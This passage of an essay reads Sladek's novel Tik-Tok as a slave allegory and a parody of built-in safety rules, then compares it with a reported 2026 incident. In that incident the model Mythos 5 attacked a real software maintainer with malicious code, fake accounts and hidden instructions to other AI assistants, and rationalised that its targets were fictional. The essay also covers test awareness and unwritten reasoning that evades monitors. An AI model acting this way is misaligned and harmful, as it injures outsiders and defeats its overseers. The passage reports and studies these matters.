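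Asimov also touched on robot slavery. Blum (2016), in *Robots, Slaves, and the Paradox of the Human Condition*, points out that in "Runaround" the engineers have given early robots "healthy slave complexes" to reassure a frightened public. He compares the Three Laws to slave codes, which were meant to preserve slavery by keeping slaves in their place. In his view, even the Third Law, which seems to protect the robot, only subjects it further to its owners. In "Robot Dreams", which Asimov published three years after Sladek's novel, a robot dreams that self-preservation is the only law and that a man calls for his people to go free. When the robot reveals that he was the man, his interrogator destroys him.

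Blum does not discuss Sladek, but his argument fits *Tik-Tok* closely. A servant that can notice problems and find ways around them needs a mind, and with a mind it can ask why it should serve. Sladek's customers want a servant that has human abilities but is not a person, and the circuits let them think they have bought one. Owners who believe in the circuits see no need to watch their robots or feel guilty about owning them.

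The same arrangement leaves robots with a very limited idea of goodness. As Tik-Tok explains while painting the dining room, a robot is good if its owners say it is, and being good means that they keep it. Nobody has ever given him a reason not to hurt people other than pleasing someone. He looks forward to Duane and Barbie telling him what a good robot he is, and to the flutter of approval inside him when they do. According to LibraryThing, which quotes the closing words from the Italian edition, the novel ends with almost the same sentence of praise, but with the word for "good" in inverted commas.

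Tik-Tok's choice of victims and his treatment of others make the book hard to read as a slave revolt in which the circuits are only a device to set it going. He murders a blind child, but not Orlando, Colonel Jitney or the judge. The stranger he stabs outside the studio is handing out leaflets with a demand for robot wages and the question of whether Lincoln freed *all* the slaves. He also does not want freedom for anyone else. While he is still living with the Studebakers, he keeps a caged bat because he enjoys controlling another creature's liberty. His own robots paint all day without pay, and when one asks why, he answers that it is because he says so.

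Reading the book as a story about safety rules that fail has a different weakness, because Sladek shows so little interest in how they fail. He never describes a circuit, and he doesn't choose among four possible explanations. He is much more precise about why people want to believe in the rules, and this connects the two readings. The owners need the circuits to be real because they want slaves who will never turn on them.

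Servitude explains Tik-Tok's manners and contempt better than it explains his cruelty, which he shares with people who have never been slaves. Judge Juggernaut, a human with no asimov circuits, obeys the law against killing people and smashes robots instead. His wife says that a man should have a hobby, and brings him milk and biscuits between robots.

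## Reviews since 1983 and the comparison with today's AI

*Tik-Tok* won the British Science Fiction Association's award for the best novel of 1983. The four books it beat included, as Grayman14 notes, Gene Wolfe's *The Citadel of the Autarch* and Brian Aldiss's *Helliconia Summer*, both solemn instalments of much larger works. Sladek's book is a comic novel of 184 pages. According to a reader on Goodreads, it was also nominated for two American prizes, the Locus Award and the John W. Campbell Award, which is named after the editor Asimov credited with the Three Laws.

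Early reviewers treated the book as black comedy. In the January 1984 issue of *White Dwarf*, Langford called it "a murderously funny romp". In April, David Pringle wrote in *Imagine* that Tik-Tok murders little children "and yet somehow Sladek keeps us laughing". A British paperback appeared the same year, and DAW Books published the novel in the United States in 1985, with a cover that R. describes as all destroyed faceplates and guns. It has since been translated into at least six languages. In 2013 Gollancz reissued it in one volume with Sladek's first two science fiction novels.

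Sladek never became well known. In The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, John Clute ranks him as the funniest and most formally inventive of modern American science fiction writers, but says that he "never gained due renown". Langford wrote in an obituary column in 2000 that critics had praised Sladek but that his books had never sold as well as he deserved. Both men were sympathetic to Sladek, since Langford was his friend and heard of his death from Clute, but the publishing history supports their view. The American publisher of *Roderick* issued about two-thirds of the text as the first part of a planned trilogy and never issued the rest.

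### What readers have made of it

Later readers have mostly liked *Tik-Tok*. Nearly 800 people have rated it on Goodreads, and about three in five gave it four or five stars. Several compare it with *American Psycho*, Bret Easton Ellis's 1991 novel about a murderous Wall Street banker, and one, Bradley, thinks Sladek's book works better in some ways. The comparison is a good one because both killers depend on other people refusing to notice the obvious.

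Antick Musings calls *Tik-Tok* a favourite killer-robot story and "full of malice". According to the review, the humans in the novel are casually murderous towards robots and each other, and there is no war of all against all only because the robots, disarmed by their asimov circuits, cannot fight back.

In a Romanian review on Goodreads, Georgiana finds three unwritten laws of Sladek's own in the novel. A robot cannot play itself in a film, because a human in disguise takes the part. It may seek only its master's benefit, and it has no name until a buyer gives it one. Unlike Asimov's laws, these depend on people to enforce them, and they hold for much of the book.

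Most of the complaints are about structure. David Raz, who read the Hebrew translation, found the book a string of unconnected anecdotes that was sometimes tedious. The Norwegian reviewer Daniel Milford thinks the slavery allegory starts very well but that Sladek then sacrifices it for jokes. The chapters' first letters run from A to Z, and one puzzled reader asks why. Clute traces the device to Oulipo, a French group of writers who worked under arbitrary formal rules. The alphabetical order does not connect the chapters to each other, so Raz's complaint still applies.

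Another reader, Kevin, objects that Tik-Tok swings between deranged killer, righteous avenger and product of his environment. Kevin is right, and Sladek also never settles why the circuits failed. Readers who want a consistent character will see this as a fault, though a smaller one if Tik-Tok is muddling the account on purpose. Thom finds the book "dated and cartoony" in places, especially the pirates who hijack the spaceship.

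Raj makes the most important criticism for anyone using the novel to think about AI. He writes that very little marks Tik-Tok out as a robot, because the character has no unusual strength or memory. Apart from his circuits, Tik-Tok is almost entirely human, with a servant's manners and a murderer's vanity.

### Sladek's robots after ChatGPT

Groce, a computer scientist at Northern Arizona University, wrote his essay on the Roderick books after the release of ChatGPT, for a column aimed at software engineers. He finds the computer science in the books unusually good, and thinks Roderick's earliest transcripts read like ChatGPT "strung out on acid". Roderick's story leads him to ask whether all AI risk is risk to humans, or whether the risk to the AIs might also be of interest. He writes that Tik-Tok, "unlike poor sweet Roderick, is a risk and a half". Considering both books, he thinks Sladek's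 own opinion of AI risk might be hard to guess.

Sladek's interviews are not much help. He told Langford he felt he should help machines take over the arts and sciences, leaving people time for important things like extracting square roots and working out payrolls. The joke relied on machines being good at sums and hopeless at everything else. But of the two robots, Sladek made the one without a safeguard the good one, so he evidently did not think a factory-fitted part decides how a robot turns out.

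Groce also believes that software engineers got much of their worldview, including their hopes and fears, from science fiction. If he is right, many of them knew Asimov's idea of built-in safety long before they came across Sladek's parody of it. In his 2023 review, Thom asks whether the novel should be revived for the age of large language models, but doesn't try to answer.

### The July 2026 incident

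One way to answer Thom is to compare the novel with a real case in which an AI model went beyond its limits. The best-documented case for this purpose dates from July 2026. Its investigators were writing about software and did not draw the parallels with Sladek's novel themselves.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards Anthropic puts on its publicly released models were off. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

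In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. It also tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. It referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

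In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the run with changes to find out whether that mistake explained the attack. During a long task, a model periodically summarises its work so far and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue, with another program simulating the internet's responses, or stopped it and asked it questions.

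After about four additions, on average, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. But when the researchers let it continue from the same summaries instead of questioning it, it attacked, and with all 16 additions it did so in every sample. When they then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Järviniemi and colleagues find those three attacks worrying, but the other 22 samples are interesting too. Asimov ranked preventing harm (the First Law) above obedience (the Second). In these replays, evidence that the target was a real person did not stop the attacks, but an explicit instruction usually did. That looks more like the Second Law than the First, although the comparison is not clean because the instruction was added on top of all the evidence.

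Mythos 5 was the worst case, but six of the seven models in the replays often attacked in situations where, when asked separately, they said an attack would harm real people. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, a later Anthropic model, which may have held back partly because it more often suspected it was being tested.

### How far the parallel goes

Mythos 5's behavior resembles the philosophy seminar scene in *Tik-Tok*, where the robot assures Keith that violence never crosses his mind and then kills him. In both cases, the machine's answers are a poor guide to what it will do. But Tik-Tok lies to protect himself, whereas Mythos 5 correctly answered that the attack would do harm, then attacked in separate runs where it had the same information but nobody asked about harm.

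The robots in Tik-Tok's gang, who think their first robbery is for a film, are a closer match. Mythos 5 concluded that its target was fictional without being told so, and on poor evidence. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file.

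Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument and counted how often each model used them when asked whether the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 used them most. Every invalid argument they found, in any model, favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task. They acknowledge that their evidence for that motive is indirect. They knew little about how the developers had trained the models, and much of their analysis relies on the models' written reasoning, which may not show how the models actually reached their conclusions.

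None of this resembles Tik-Tok's account of himself. He looks for new kinds of wrong to do, whereas nothing in the replays points to resentment or an interest in evil for its own sake. In a taped lecture, Dr Weaverson warns of robots that commit crimes for their owners' benefit. That comes much closer to describing Mythos 5, although Tik-Tok rightly thinks it does not describe him.

The same researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, while no other model exceeded 8 per cent. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89 per cent of its runs it stated that the results it was getting were fabricated. When Mythos 5 stopped short of an attack, its written reasoning mostly described a practical obstacle, such as being unable to get an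 email account, so it would presumably have attacked more often if attacking had been easier.

Anthropic's later models did far better. Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in 0.3 per cent of runs and Opus 5.5 in none. But they were also much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect a test of their alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 per cent of its runs. The researchers therefore cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests. Tik-Tok describes a similar problem when he remarks that licensing tests became less certain as robots grew more intelligent.

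The parallel is weakest on the failure of Tik-Tok's asimov circuits, for which he is best known. Mythos 5 has no equivalent part. Developers change a model's behaviour through alignment training, which adjusts the same network that does everything else, so an Officer Wiggins would have no separate component to check against a record. Anthropic does have separate programs that screen for hacking, but these were the safeguards that were off, so the incident doesn't show whether they would have worked. In this respect Mythos 5 was more like Sladek's army robots, which were rumoured to have an override.

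Researchers are now attempting something closer to Nancy's proposal at the seminar to probe a robot's mental states while it paints. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a change of direction at the Anthropic team that studies the internal workings of its Claude models, which include Mythos. Reading a model's answers and written reasoning may catch fewer problems in future, because models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The team therefore wants monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Tik-Tok is right to fear Nancy's idea more than the policeman's radio, because probing might show what he is thinking and not just whether his parts are in order.

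Lindsey also reports that alignment training often generalizes poorly, so attempts to shape Claude's character may change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The replay results are consistent with this. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, although they could not test this.

However, *Teaching Claude Why*, which Kutasov and colleagues published on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* in May 2026, gives evidence that safety training can carry over to new situations. The researchers tested models on fictional dilemmas in which a model acting on its own had a chance to misbehave. Training models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, a very different task, reduced the models' own misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did documents explaining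 how Claude should act and why. Training on cases like those in the test raised scores on that test but did not improve results in separate audits.

Tik-Tok had a narrow education, in which being good meant pleasing his owners. The experiments in *Teaching Claude Why* suggest that, at least in training a language model, giving reasons can help where drilling on examples does not. But the experiments used older Claude models and were published two months before Mythos 5 attacked the maintainer.
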